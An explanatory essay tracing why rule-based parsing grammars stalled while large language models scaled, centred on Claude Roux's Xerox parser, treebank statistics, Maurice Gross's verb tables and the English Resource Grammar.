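# Why Hand-Written Grammars for Parsing Language Stalled While Large Language Models Scaled

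## Hand-written grammars, trained parsers and language models

A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, such as which words group into phrases, which noun is the subject of the verb and what each modifier belongs to. From the 1960s on, linguists and programmers built parsers around hand-written grammars, which are sets of rules about word classes, phrases and grammatical relations. During the 1990s most researchers turned to trained parsers, which learn how to choose between possible analyses, and often learn the rules too, from sentences that people have already analysed. Since about 2018 large language models, which learn by predicting words in ordinary text, have taken over most of the jobs people wanted parsers for.

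One such job is grammar checking, because a sentence the parser fails to analyse may well contain a mistake (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*). More often the parse was an intermediate product. Kim, in *Large Language Models & Symbolic Structures*, describes the older arrangement, in which one program turned text into a symbolic structure and a second used that structure to translate, answer questions or hold a dialogue. Japanese puts the verb last, so a program translating "I open the box" into Japanese had to identify "the box" as the object of "open" before it could order the words. Some parsers output a list of dependencies, which are labelled relations between two words, such as "object of" or "subject of". Others output a tree of nested phrases.

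### A grammar of seven rules

The context-free grammar is the most widely used kind of grammar for parsing language. Each rule specifies that one symbol can consist of a sequence of other symbols, regardless of the symbols around it. Seven rules are enough to parse "Bill saw the man with the telescope".

| | Rule | In words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S → NP VP | a sentence is a noun phrase and a verb phrase | Bill + saw the man |
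| 2 | NP → Name | a noun phrase can be a name | Bill |
| 3 | NP → Det Noun | or a determiner and a noun | the + man |
| 4 | NP → NP PP | or a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase | the man + with the telescope |
| 5 | VP → Verb NP | a verb phrase can be a verb and a noun phrase | saw + the man |
| 6 | VP → VP PP | or a verb phrase and a prepositional phrase | saw the man + with the telescope |
| 7 | PP → Prep NP | a prepositional phrase is a preposition and a noun phrase | with + the telescope |

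The rules come with a word list in which "Bill" is a Name, "saw" is a Verb, "the" is a Det, "man" and "telescope" are Nouns, and "with" is a Prep.

The parser works upwards from the words. It looks up the class of each one, and rule 2 makes "Bill" a noun phrase. Rule 3 joins "the" and "man", and does the same for "the" and "telescope". Rule 7 puts "with" in front of "the telescope" to make a prepositional phrase, and rule 5 makes "saw the man" a verb phrase. Now the parser has a prepositional phrase left over and two places to put it. Rule 6 attaches it to "saw the man", which means that Bill used the telescope:

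```
S
├─ NP  Bill
└─ VP
   ├─ VP
   │  ├─ Verb  saw
   │  └─ NP    the man
   └─ PP  with the telescope
```

Rule 4 attaches it to "the man", which means that the man had the telescope, and rule 5 then adds the verb:

```
S
├─ NP  Bill
└─ VP
   ├─ Verb  saw
   └─ NP
      ├─ NP  the man
      └─ PP  with the telescope
```

Either way, rule 1 completes the sentence. The standard algorithm, CKY (after Cocke, Kasami and Younger, who found it independently), keeps a table with one cell for every stretch of the sentence, so it never analyses the same stretch twice. It ends with both trees in the table and no basis for choosing between them.

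The sentence is ambiguous because the grammar allows several analyses of it. Each tree takes seven rule applications, six of which are the same in both. Deleting rule 6 would remove the first tree, but also the sensible reading of "Bill saw the man on Tuesday", and without rule 4 the grammar could not produce the phrase "the man with the beard". The word list identifies "telescope" only as a Noun, so replacing it with "beard" produces the same two trees, although no reader would think Bill used a beard to see the man. According to *Constituency Parsing* (Singh, 2024), choosing between the trees requires knowing which words tend to go together, how the real world works, and what earlier sentences or conversations established.

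Readers don't notice most of the ambiguity that a parser faces, though they see the telescope ambiguity once someone points it out. Malouf and Nerbonne's *Statistical parsing* gives the example "The tourist saw museums". Since "saw" is also a noun, a parser can read the whole string as one noun phrase, meaning museums of some kind to do with tourist saws. Any structural rule that excluded this nonsensical reading would also exclude "the circular saw blades".

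### The grammar writer's day

Writing a grammar means adding rules to accept grammatical sentences and restricting rules to reject ungrammatical ones. *A symbolic linguistics framework in Rust*, a tutorial from vgel.me, goes through the first few rounds of this process and remarks that "eventually, you have to stop." A grammar with a single class of verbs accepts "Mary fell" and "Mary kissed Sue", but it also accepts "Robert said", which is not a sentence. Splitting the verbs into those that take no object, those that take one, and those that take a clause, with a separate rule for each, fixes this. But the grammar then rejects "Mary gave Sue the book", which has two objects, and a rule for two objects still doesn't cover "Mary gave the book to Sue".

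Professional teams followed the same cycle with tens of thousands of sentences. Suzuki (2002), in *A Development Environment for Large-scale Multi-lingual Parsing Systems*, describes the routine at Microsoft Research, which was developing grammars for seven languages. The grammarian runs the parser on a text and looks at the trees. If a phrase is missing, the grammarian can apply the rule that should have built it and see, in colour, which of its conditions held and which failed. After changing the rule, the grammarian runs a regression test, which reparses a stored collection of sentences whose trees the grammarian has approved and highlights every tree that has changed. The grammarian double-clicks a new tree to approve it if it is better, or reworks the rule if it is worse.

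A typical collection held 10,000 to 30,000 sentences and took two to six minutes to run. The group ran such tests many times a day, according to *Tools for Large-Scale Parser Development* (2000), and by 2002 an automatic test also ran every night. Such frequent testing made sense because, as de Paiva and King write in *Designing Testsuites for Grammar-based Systems in Applications*, "even small changes may have an unforeseeable impact" in a complex system.

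"Rule" can mean very different things in such systems. Each Microsoft grammar had only about 100 to 150 phrase-structure rules, but a single rule could run to hundreds of lines of code, with conditions on the words, their classes and the phrases inside them. Grammar writers also built in some ways to decide where a phrase attaches. Microsoft's parser first attached phrases like "with the telescope" at a default position, and a second component then looked for a better one.

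Test suites for grammars can include sentences that a grammar should reject as well as ones it should accept. *HP - NL Test Suite* (Flickinger, Friedman and colleagues, 1987), compiled at Hewlett-Packard, includes "Abrams became a manager", which a grammar should accept, and "Abrams became in the office", which it should reject. In *Dimensions of Deep Grammar Validation*, Flickinger (2005) combined invented examples like these with text from real sources to test the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-written grammar begun in 1993. Flickinger wanted the grammar to handle more text, stay linguistically precise, run fast, and keep producing the analyses its users already relied on, but found that these aims conflict. Handling more text is close to what grammar writers call coverage, the share of sentences in ordinary text for which a grammar yields a complete analysis. Loosening a rule raises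 coverage but usually admits more wrong analyses along with the right ones.

Tests of this kind also miss some problems. Microsoft's tests compared a grammar's output with its earlier output, so they caught damage but gave little idea of how good the grammar was. Suzuki acknowledges this, and the group kept a separate set of unseen sentences to measure coverage. Bröker (2000), in *Improving Testsuites via Instrumentation*, recorded which rules of a large German grammar were used during testing and found that two large test suites exercised less than half of the grammar.

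### Treebanks and probabilities

A treebank is a collection of sentences whose structures people have marked. The best known is the Penn Treebank, whose *Wall Street Journal* portion has about 50,000 sentences. Choi (2019), in *Parsing (Trees)*, gives 40,000 as the usual number for training and 2,400 for testing. Annotators generally start from a parser's output and correct it by hand. The work is slow, and Suzuki notes that the bracketing instructions for the Penn Treebank fill more than 300 pages. Linguists still have to decide the right structure for each sentence, but a program generalises from their decisions.

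The simplest way for the program to generalise is to count. Oregon State University's *Symbolic Natural Language Processing* supposes a treebank with 1,000 verb phrases, 200 of which consist of a smaller verb phrase and a prepositional phrase, as in rule 6. Then

P(VP → VP PP) = 200 / 1,000 = 0.2

The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of all the rules in it. Choi's teaching grammar, built for a sentence of the same shape as the one about Bill, also gives rule 6 a probability of 0.2, and gives rule 4, which attaches the phrase to the noun, 0.7. Everything else in the two trees is identical, down to the words, so the other factors cancel:

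P(Bill has the telescope) / P(the man has the telescope) = 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29

The second tree is 3.5 times as probable as the first, and the parser returns it.

With these numbers it will also attach the telescope to the man in every other sentence with this structure. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Statistical Constituency Parsing*, show why adjusting the numbers doesn't help. In "Workers dumped sacks into a bin" the last phrase belongs to the verb, and in "fishermen caught tons of herring" it belongs to the noun. A grammar with one fixed probability for each rule must get one of them wrong. The correct attachment depends on the words themselves, since "dumped" goes with "into" and "tons" goes with "of". A lexicalised grammar therefore ties most of its rules to individual words, but this makes the counts tiny. Even a big treebank may contain no case of "dumped" with both "sacks" and "into",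 in which case the estimated probability is zero. Michael Collins's 1999 parser avoided this problem by splitting each rule into smaller events, such as "dumped" taking "sacks" somewhere to its right, which occur often enough to count.

A rule's probability also depends on position in the sentence. In a corpus of recorded conversations cited by Jurafsky and Martin, 91 per cent of subjects were pronouns, but only 34 per cent of objects were. A plain rule has the same probability in both positions, so the usual remedy is to split the noun phrase symbol into two, one for subjects and one for objects. Such refinements made parsers much more accurate. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Statistical Parsing*, a grammar of more than 10,000 rules taken directly from the Penn Treebank scores only 73 per cent on a measure that combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the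 share of correct phrases found. The best parsers score above 90.

Later trained parsers used no list of rules. Jurafsky and Martin describe one from 2019 that uses a neural network to score every stretch of a sentence as a possible phrase, then finds the tree with the highest total score. It still had to be trained on marked trees.

### What a language model predicts

A language model is trained to predict the next or a missing word, or piece of a word, from the text around it. It outputs a list of candidates with a probability for each. In Kim's example, a sentence begins "The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is a private land-grant research university in", and the next word is "Cambridge". The text already contains the answer, so nobody has to annotate it. The training program hides the word, compares the model's prediction with it, and adjusts the model slightly. Any text can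 be used this way, so far more training material is available than any treebank contains.

Predicting words was an old idea, and grammars can do it too. A probabilistic grammar gives every sentence a probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of all its trees, and from such sums one can calculate the probability of each possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin show why this can be useful with a sentence that begins "the contract ended with a loss of 7 cents after". The simple language models of the time used only the last two words, and "7 cents" is little help in predicting "after". The useful clues are the earlier words "contract" and "ended", which a grammar can connect. The grammar's context is limited to the earlier words of the same sentence, while present-day models can often use a whole document through attention, an operation that takes a weighted mixture of information from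 other positions in the text.

Such a model never has to output a tree, but predicting the next word well can depend on which reading of a sentence is right. If the text continues "The man lowered it and", the likely next words depend on whether "it" is the telescope, and therefore on who was holding the telescope. Kim holds that predicting the next word forces a model to encode useful structure and knowledge implicitly. Experiments have to test whether this is true and what part context plays.

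### From the 1960s to 2026

- 1960s: Building on Noam Chomsky's formal grammars of 1956, researchers find the CKY algorithm.
- 1968–1971: At MIT Terry Winograd writes SHRDLU, which parses typed commands and carries them out in a simulated world of blocks.
- 1993: Work begins on the English Resource Grammar, which Bender (2023) describes as under continuous development ever since.
- Mid-1990s: The Penn Treebank comes out, and grammars with probabilities estimated from treebanks become the dominant method.
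- 2007: A hand-written grammar at Xerox reaches 60,000 rules.
- 2013–2018: Neural networks trained separately for each task displace most systems that parse first.
- 2018–2026: Developers train large language models on plain text and adapt them to translation, question answering and dialogue.

The periods overlap a good deal. In the mid-1990s, Abney wrote in *Statistical Methods and Linguistics* that statistical methods had gone from almost unknown to indispensable in computational linguistics in ten years, but the Microsoft and Xerox grammars were still growing years later.

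### Why did one stall and the other scale?

Claude Roux, who wrote the Xerox parser, says that such systems "could never work" and that language models succeed because they compress the whole context into a vector, a list of numbers. veqq reproduced Roux's comment in *Lobsters Interview with Claudius* in June 2026. Roux spent three decades on this work and is an excellent source on how large the grammars became, what the team tried and where performance fell. But experience with one approach cannot establish why it stalled or why another succeeded. Grammars might have stalled because language is hard to capture in rules, because nobody found a good way to choose among the analyses they produced, or because funding went elsewhere. Language models might have succeeded because of their use of context, the amount of text they were trained on, or the computing power behind them.

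Other builders' accounts can show whether Roux's experience was typical. Counts of rules, failed sentences and competing readings can show whether each new rule helped less than the one before, and contests on the same sentences can show where trained systems did better and by how much. The record of commercial products shows how paying customers judged the results. The most direct evidence for the claim about context comes from experiments in which researchers shorten or scramble the text given to a neural model and measure how much its performance drops.

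## One builder's account: Claude Roux and the Xerox parser

Claude Roux began a doctorate in computational linguistics in Montreal in 1989, when new symbolic ways of implementing grammars were, as he remembers it, "really hot". He defended his thesis in 1996, according to his biography in *Analyse symbolique et langages de programmation*, a talk announcement from the French engineering school EPITA. The Xerox Research Centre Europe in Grenoble then hired him, and he spent nearly 20 years there developing the Xerox Incremental Parser (XIP), which he had outlined in his thesis. The Korean internet company Naver later bought the laboratory, and Roux has worked for Naver since 2017.

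Alex Alejandre interviewed Roux in June 2026, mostly about programming languages, and veqq posted the interview on Lobsters, a discussion site for programmers. In it, Alejandre quotes an earlier comment by Roux on why parsers like XIP failed. Roux doesn't take any of it back, and replies that it was "a very nice journey" but that symbolic methods have been replaced.

About 20 linguists wrote grammars for the parser in eight languages, including English, French, Spanish and Japanese. By 2007 the English grammar had 60,000 rules and XIP could parse 3,000 words a second, or a 100,000-word novel in about 33 seconds. But Roux, who compares language to sand ("the more you try to grab, the more you leak"), says that "nothing actually scaled up".

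### Rules in layers

Aït-Mokhtar, Chanod and Roux (2002) describe XIP's design in *Robustness beyond Shallowness*. XIP chose among analyses as it went along, whereas a parser that fills a CKY table keeps every analysis the grammar allows and needs a way to choose among them at the end. The linguists arranged XIP's rules in ordered layers, and each layer added to what the earlier ones had built. The parser never backtracked to try an alternative to an earlier decision.

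To parse "Bill saw the man with the telescope", the parser first needs the possible classes of each word. Xerox stored its dictionaries as transducers, graphs in which words with letters in common share part of a path. Given "men", a transducer returns "man, plural, noun". Roux says that sharing paths could shrink a lexicon to less than a megabyte. The dictionary lists "saw" as both a noun and a verb, and disambiguation rules then discard one of them based on the neighbouring words.

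Next come the chunking rules, which group the words into short, flat phrases called chunks:

[Bill] [saw] [the man] [with the telescope]

Dependency rules then connect words in different chunks. One rule makes "Bill" the subject of "saw", and another makes "man" its object. Both relations are correct whoever had the telescope, so the parser can output them without first deciding where the last chunk belongs, which it would have to do to build a complete tree.

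So if a sentence contains a construction that no rule covers, XIP loses a relation or two but still returns the rest, whereas a grammar that has to build a whole tree may return nothing. Coverage, which counts only complete analyses, is therefore a poor measure of XIP. However, XIP cannot correct its early mistakes. If a disambiguation rule labels "saw" as a noun in "The tourist saw museums", the sentence has no verb when it reaches the dependency rules, so no subject rule can apply.

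The order of the rules also does some of the grammarian's work. The 2002 paper has a pair of subject rules in which the second accepts a verb that the first has left without a subject. A simplified pair for French might run:

1. If a noun phrase stands directly before a verb, its noun is the subject of the verb.
2. If a verb still has no subject and a noun phrase stands directly after it, that noun is the subject.

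In "Marie lit le livre" (Marie reads the book), rule 1 makes "Marie" the subject. Rule 2 would otherwise make "livre" a subject too, but it doesn't apply because the verb already has one, so a later rule can make "livre" the object. In "le livre que lit Marie" (the book that Marie reads), "que" separates "livre" from the verb, so rule 1 doesn't apply and rule 2 correctly makes "Marie" the subject. Neither rule needs a list of the constructions in which French puts its subjects last, because rule 2 applies only when rule 1 hasn't already given the verb a subject.

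These two rules are easy to break. French also allows "le livre que lit chaque soir Marie" (the book that Marie reads every evening), where "chaque soir" directly follows the verb, so rule 2 wrongly makes it the subject. If the grammarian bars nouns of time from being subjects in rule 2, that fixes this example but breaks "le calme qu'apporte le soir" (the calm that evening brings), where "le soir" is the subject. The difference lies in the verb, since an evening can bring something but can't read. So the grammarian has to record which kinds of noun can be the subject of each verb, and French has thousands of verbs. Adding this kind of information about individual words lexicalises a grammar, and Roux says that his team had to lexicalise its grammars as far as possible.

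Speed was the part of the problem that Roux solved. His EPITA talk was to cover the tricks that made parsing possible on machines with 16 megabytes of memory. One of them goes back to his thesis and turns the search for the right rule into arithmetic. In a simple version, each word class gets a number that is double the one before, say 1 for determiners, 2 for adjectives and 4 for nouns. A rule that builds a noun phrase from a determiner and a noun then has the number 1 + 4 = 5, and a rule that includes an adjective has the number 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. When the parser comes to a determiner and a noun, it adds their values and goes straight to rule 5 without trying any of the others. (The sum is the same for "man the" as for "the man", so such a grammar needs separate statements about word order.)

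He learned a related trick from the people around Alain Colmerauer, who invented Prolog, a programming language built on logical rules. They indexed each rule by its first element, which in a grammar is often a word or a word class, so the program tried only the rules filed under the current item. With indexes like these, adding another thousand rules about other words slows the program very little.

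### From 612 rules to 60,000

The French grammar of 2002 was small. It had 612 rules, of which 292 were for disambiguation, 121 for chunking and 199 for dependencies, and it ran at 1,300 words a second. Aït-Mokhtar, Chanod and Roux measured its precision, the share of reported relations that were correct, and its recall, the share of relations in the text that the parser found.

| Relation | Precision | Recall |
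|---|---|---|
| Subject of a verb | 93.45% | 89.36% |
| Complement of a verb | 90.62% | 86.56% |

These are good scores for 612 rules. They also leave plenty of mistakes in running text, because a sentence has several relations and a reader needs all of them. Consider a sentence with two verbs, each of which has a subject and one complement. If the parser's misses were independent of one another, the chance of its finding all four relations would be

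0.8936 × 0.8936 × 0.8656 × 0.8656 ≈ 0.60

The true figure is probably higher, since misses tend to cluster in difficult sentences. Even so, a parser that finds nearly nine in ten subjects may well analyze a third of the longer sentences incompletely.

Five years later Roux's English grammar had almost a hundred times as many rules. The comparison is rough because the languages differ and teams count rules differently. A single rule in the Microsoft grammars could run to hundreds of lines, and another team might have counted each of its conditions separately. If the Xerox team counted each word-specific rule as one, the move towards lexical grammars could account for most of the growth, since a few thousand verbs with a handful of rules each would be enough. This is a guess, because Roux doesn't break down the 60,000.

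Still, the comparison shows that adding rules did not slow the parser down much, if at all. Between the two dates, the number of rules grew about a hundredfold, and the speed more than doubled, from 1,300 words a second to 3,000. Faster computers account for some of that gain, but they could hardly have made up for the slowdown if running time had grown in proportion to the size of the grammar. So when Roux says that nothing scaled up, he can't mean that big grammars were too slow to run on ordinary sentences.

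Roux also gives the size and speed of the 60,000-rule grammar but not its accuracy, which would be the most useful number. If it found 97 per cent of subjects, the extra rules had helped a good deal and the trouble lay elsewhere. If it found 91 per cent, the team had spent years gaining a point or two. The image of sand running through the fingers suggests something closer to the second, but it isn't a measurement, and either result would have felt futile to people who wanted a perfect parser.

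In 2002 Roux thought differently. Hand-written grammars already had a reputation for breaking down on real text, but he, Aït-Mokhtar and Chanod denied that such failures were inherent in hand-written rules. They blamed the way earlier parsers had applied their rules, and thought that working in layers would correct it. They had some grounds for confidence, since Chanod had taken part in a 1995 contest at Xerox in which hand-written rules beat a statistical program at labelling French words with their parts of speech. The 2002 scores also gave their view some support. Roux must have changed his mind later, either from trying to get beyond 90 per cent or from watching language models do what his parser couldn't.

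### What counted as working

It is odd to say that a parser "could never work" when a laboratory used it for 20 years. Roux, posting on Lobsters as Claudius, says in *De‐bloating Javascript*, a discussion of one of his later projects, that a few European laboratories still use XIP. People presumably wouldn't keep using a parser for that long unless it was useful to them.

Roux had set himself a much harder target than picking out who did what to whom in a pile of documents. He describes his career as "the pursuit of a perfect parser", and says in the interview that he had wanted to talk to a computer and create things just by speaking. A parser can be useful for the first task and still be nowhere near the second, so "could never work" doesn't mean that XIP was useless.

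Machine translation was the laboratory's main goal for much of this time. Roux recalls that after the fall of the Berlin Wall, it looked like the way to welcome new countries. In one of his own attempts, he used an invented intermediate language called Lingvata. Its nouns had case endings, like those of the Latin he had studied at school, which showed whether a noun was a subject or an object regardless of its position in the sentence. Roux built a system that generated Lingvata sentences from XIP's dependencies, which supplied the information needed to choose the endings. He admits that he "hadn't come up with the best solution", and considers translation almost solved today by other means.

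The interview, as veqq gives it, also includes more ordinary reasons why the work was hard to extend. Every language needed people who knew it. The linguists working on Japanese were delighted that they could name their categories, functions and dependencies in Japanese, after which Roux "couldn't read a single thing". Collections of text came in a variety of character encodings. Roux had built Python into XIP so that rules could call Python functions, but Python kept failing on strings with mixed encodings, and he ended up writing his own programming language to get round the problem. These difficulties took up the rule writers' time but had nothing to do with whether rules can describe a language.

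Roux had the same trouble with that programming language, later called TAMGU. Its grammar needed 400 rules, and he found that the more he wanted to add, the more "impossible to manage" it became. A grammar is far easier to write for a programming language than for English, because the language's author decides what is allowed and can ban anything ambiguous. If 400 rules for such a language were already hard to keep in order, then part of the trouble with 60,000 rules may have been that any large set of interacting rules is hard to maintain. Regression tests like Microsoft's exist because of this problem, but they only reduce it.

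Roux still uses rules. His current project, PREDIBAG, supervises language models with Prolog-style rules. A rule can inspect the code a model has written and intercept it if, for instance, it tries to import a tool for fetching data from the internet. Claudius calls formal grammars and logical rules "very efficient" for controlling agents, language models that carry out tasks on their own. In the interview, Roux argues that using one language model to check another "carries no guarantee", while a rule does the same thing every time and leaves a trace.

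Roux reports that an earlier version reached 98 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a model that scored only 60 per cent by itself. The two figures may not be comparable because, by Roux's description, the program had the model write Python code and then tested whether the code produced the dataset's expected values. Access to the answers would give the program an advantage over the model alone. The approach still makes sense, because computer code has a fixed grammar. In Lisp, as Roux points out, only a few things can follow an opening parenthesis. His rules do well on such a language, which suggests that the openness of human language caused at least some of XIP's difficulties.

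### The contests of 2016 and 2017

Roux says that his team still won competitions as late as 2016 and 2017, "but to no avail". The 2016 contest was part of SemEval, a recurring series in which research groups run their systems on the same texts. Brun, Perez and Roux (2016) describe their entry in *XRCE at SemEval-2016 Task 5*. The task was to analyse the opinions in reviews. Given a sentence like "The pasta was wonderful but our waiter ignored us", a system had to identify a positive opinion of the pasta and a negative opinion of the waiter.

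A parser is useful here because the sentence contains one positive word and one negative one, and a program that only counts such words can't tell which describes the pasta. A dependency between "wonderful" and "pasta" keeps the two judgements apart. Classifiers made the judgements themselves. These were programs that had learned from labelled examples how to weigh properties such as word classes and dependencies. Brun, Perez and Roux call XIP a "feature factory" because it extracted these properties from each sentence and passed them to the classifiers.

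The system came first of 28 at deciding whether English opinions were positive or negative, with 88.1 per cent correct, and tenth of 18 at finding the targets of the opinions. The claim of a win is therefore accurate for one part of the contest. The winning system was a hybrid. Nine years after the 60,000-rule grammar, the people who knew XIP best were leaving the final decision to a trained program. We can't tell from the ranking how much the parser contributed, because the other 27 systems used different classifiers and training as well as different parsing. Measuring its contribution would require running the same classifiers with and without XIP's output.

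The tenth place is more surprising than the first, because the target of an opinion is usually a noun or a short noun phrase, which chunking rules exist to find. Part of the explanation is that the team set the classifier to consider too wide a window of words around each candidate, and a narrower one would have scored better. This is mildly awkward for someone who holds that context is everything, but extra context helps a system only if it can tell which parts matter. More surrounding words give the classifier more properties to weigh, and with a limited number of marked examples it will find some accidental patterns among them.

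Roux says the team's second win came in 2017, when it ranked first in a campaign IBM organised to extract information from legal documents. He doesn't give the score or the number of competitors, or say whether trained classifiers again made the decisions. The win shows that the parser was still worth entering in a contest, but it doesn't help much in judging hand-written rules against trained systems.

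### Five claims to test

Roux's comment runs several explanations together. They can be separated, and some could be true while others are false.

| Claim | What Roux saw of it himself | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules leak: however many there are, sentences escape them | Years of adding rules, up to 60,000 | Failures and wrong readings, counted as a grammar grows |
| Grammars have to become lexical | His team's own move to rules about individual words | The gain in accuracy when a parser's rules take account of words |
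| Context is what matters | The limits of parsing one sentence at a time | The loss when researchers shorten or scramble a system's context |
| Grammars for whole paragraphs perform badly | The team's attempt to write them | Speed and accuracy, measured separately |
| Language models work because they compress the context into a vector | Nothing from XIP; he uses and studies such models | Experiments on what the models store and use |

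Roux is a very good witness on the first two claims. He has no motive to exaggerate the failure of his life's work, and he says he finds the conclusion hard to accept, which is a reason to believe he is sincere. His sincerity doesn't show that he is right about the cause, and he knows XIP's design far better than any other. XIP settled each question in turn and never went back. A grammar that kept all its analyses and let a trained program choose among them might fail in different places, or less often.

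Roux may also be misremembering when the team recognized the importance of context. He says they discovered "very early" that it was all that mattered, but he gives no date. He said this after language models had succeeded, when the importance of context was widely accepted, and people who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it. Notes or papers from the time would settle the question. The 2002 paper expresses confidence that hand-written rules had no built-in flaw, which at least shows that Roux wasn't yet as pessimistic as he later became.

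The most interesting part of the testimony is the team's attempt to write grammars that applied to a full paragraph instead of a sentence, using the paragraph's other sentences as context. When they tried this, "the performance would plummet". This part of the testimony is also the least complete, because Roux doesn't say whether the parser became slow or inaccurate, which would mean quite different things.

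Suppose the problem was speed. A dependency rule connects two words, and a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words. Five such sentences have 950 pairs if parsed one at a time, but 4,950, about five times as many, if parsed together as a single 100-word stretch. For rules that involve three words, the number of combinations rises about 28 times, from 5,700 to 161,700. A fivefold slowdown would have left XIP running at about 600 words a second, which is tolerable, and a 28-fold slowdown at about 100. Faster computers would eventually make up for either slowdown, so paragraph grammars would have stalled only because the team tried them too soon.

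Accuracy would be a more serious problem. In a paragraph about a man, a telescope and a beard, the rule for "it" has to choose among several nouns in earlier sentences, and the syntax rules that work well inside a sentence are little help. A noun phrase directly before a verb is usually its subject, but no similar regularity identifies the right noun three sentences back. Each further sentence adds more wrong candidates than right ones, and a parser that never backtracks has to keep whichever one it picks. On this reading, faster machines would not have prevented the mistakes, because the team had the context but no usable way to weigh it, much like the classifier with too wide a window in 2016.

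Roux's emphasis on context is also hard to reconcile with other things he says in the same interview. World knowledge is different from context, and XIP had access to some of it through ontologies, which are structured lists of kinds of things and how they relate. An ontology that classes telescopes as optical instruments and beards as hair could help with "Bill saw the man with the telescope" without any more surrounding text. Roux complains that Prolog can only deal with what somebody has put into its knowledge base, which he calls "the closed-world problem", and the same limit applies to any parser that depends on a hand-made list. He says language models have "a lot of knowledge but few competencies". If that is right, a model might handle the telescope sentence better than XIP mainly because its training text contained so much about telescopes, rather than because of the length of its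 context.

The last claim goes beyond what Roux could learn from building parsers. His experience can establish that XIP lacked a good way of using a whole paragraph, and perhaps that this hurt it. But learning whether language models compress everything into one vector requires studying how they work inside. Finding out which of their many differences from XIP matters requires changing one difference at a time, which nobody could do with a grammar that 20 linguists had written by hand.

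## What other grammar builders say

Roux's team found that more and more of its rules had to be about individual words. The French linguist Maurice Gross had already measured how much rules can depend on individual words by checking thousands of French verbs one at a time. Roux eventually gave up on describing a language by hand, but Gross thought linguists should do much more of it.

### Gross's verb tables

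Gross (1934–2001) trained as an engineer and came to linguistics in the 1950s through a machine translation laboratory. Around 1970 his group at the University of Paris 7 began building a lexicon-grammar, a set of tables that record which sentence patterns each verb allows. Each row is a verb and each column is a pattern, and a team of linguists marks the cells with a plus or a minus. A miniature version for English might look like this:

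| Verb | Takes an object | Has a passive | Takes a "that" clause | Takes an object and "to" someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resemble | + | − | − | − |
| eat | + | + | − | − |
| devour | + | + | − | − |
| believe | + | + | + | − |
| give | + | + | − | + |

"Eat" and "devour" have the same row, so they form one class. A fifth column, for verbs that can drop their object, would split them, because "Bill ate" is a sentence and "Bill devoured" isn't.

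In *Lexicon-Grammar and the Syntactic Analysis of French* (1984), Gross reports that the team classified about 10,000 verbs by 500 properties and got about 8,000 classes. At most 2,000 of those classes can have held more than one verb, so at least 6,000 verbs were alone in their class. When two verbs shared a class, Gross could always find another property that separated them.

Ten years later the count was about 12,000 verbs and 400 properties, and Gross (1994) concluded in *Constructing Lexicon-Grammars* that "no two verbs have the same syntactic properties". These counts treat each sense of a verb as a separate verb. Laporte's *In memoriam Maurice Gross* explains that "John missed his daughter" and "John missed the target" need separate entries, and gives a total of 15,000 entries. According to a contributor to LINGUIST List's *Verb Classes*, the team started with about 6,000 frequent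 verbs and ended with 12,000 entries. Gross also indexed 26,000 French verbal idioms, like "make ends meet", and 12,000 adverbial idioms.

These results are less damaging to rules than they sound. Fourteen yes-or-no properties allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different rows, enough for 10,000 verbs all to differ even if each property is perfectly orderly on its own. Gross's own counts also show plenty of order. About 3,700 of the verbs take one direct object and nothing else, 1,800 take no object at all, and only one takes two objects that both begin with "de". A rule for forming the passive applies to thousands of verbs.

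But the rule also needs a list of the verbs it applies to, and Gross complained that linguists didn't make such lists. In one of his examples, Max looks *at* his egg but concentrates *on* it, and nobody can work out the preposition from a general principle. Learners of English often get these wrong, yet Gross knew of no linguist who had thought of compiling a reasonably complete list of verbs with their prepositions.

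Gross made the same complaint in "On the failure of generative grammar", published in the journal *Language* in 1979. The article criticises the way linguists worked and isn't an early version of Roux's view, despite its title. According to the *Foreword* to a memorial volume for Gross, it points out cases where linguists made general claims without checking them against particular facts. Laporte often heard people call Gross a pessimist because he had so little confidence in rules, but Gross was optimistic about lists. The 1984 tables numbered about 50, averaging 200 rows by 40 columns, or 400,000 cells in total. That was an enormous amount of checking, but six to ten linguists finished it.

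Gross's team did manage to describe the verbs of French, at least for the properties in its tables, so Roux's picture of language as sand that leaks through the fingers doesn't quite fit them. The result was a description of French, not a parser. Gross's sketch of a parser finds the verbs in a sentence, looks up their rows in the tables and tries to match the permitted patterns to the text. Often several patterns match. English "smoke" would need separate entries for smoking tobacco, smoking meat and smoking someone out of a room, and a parser has to consider all of them whenever it comes to the word. Idioms are a partial exception, because a writer who uses the words of an idiom nearly always means the idiom. Otherwise, a more detailed dictionary gives the parser better information but also more entries to choose from.

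Laporte claims that automatically learned information can't compete with hand-made lexicons because it is only approximate. He gives no parsing scores to support this. The hand-made lexicons may well be more accurate than anything a program had extracted by then, but a parser with an exact dictionary and no way to choose between possible parses could still make more mistakes than one that chooses well using an approximate dictionary.

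### A grammar with 398 rules

Most of the information in the English Resource Grammar, which is now 33 years old, is also in its dictionary. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 version has only 398 rules, including both those that build phrases and those that form words like plurals, but 44,366 dictionary entries of 1,398 types. If the Xerox team did count every fact about a word as a rule, its grammar with 60,000 rules and this one with 398 could be roughly the same size.

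The grammar follows a theory called head-driven phrase structure grammar. Every word and phrase has a set of features, and two words or phrases can combine only if their features are compatible. A word's type supplies most of its features. "Law" has two entries of different types, one for ordinary uses and one for when a clause follows, as in "There is a law that...". "Incumbent" needs an unusual type because it requires "it" as its subject, then a phrase with "on" or "upon", then an infinitive, as in "It is incumbent on you to speak plainly". Bender and Emerson (2021), in *Computational linguistics and grammar engineering*, count more than 60 types just for words that determine who performs the action of a following infinitive, many of which linguists had never discussed.

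The types form a hierarchy, so the grammarian can state a fact about many words once, on a type they all inherit from. This helps with Roux's problem of large, unmanageable rule sets, because a correction in one place reaches every word it should, but it doesn't remove the problem. Bender and Emerson describe research by Antske Fokkens showing that the form of a grammar depends partly on the order in which its author dealt with different constructions. An early decision about questions, for example, limits what the author can later do about relative clauses, and by then many other rules depend on that decision.

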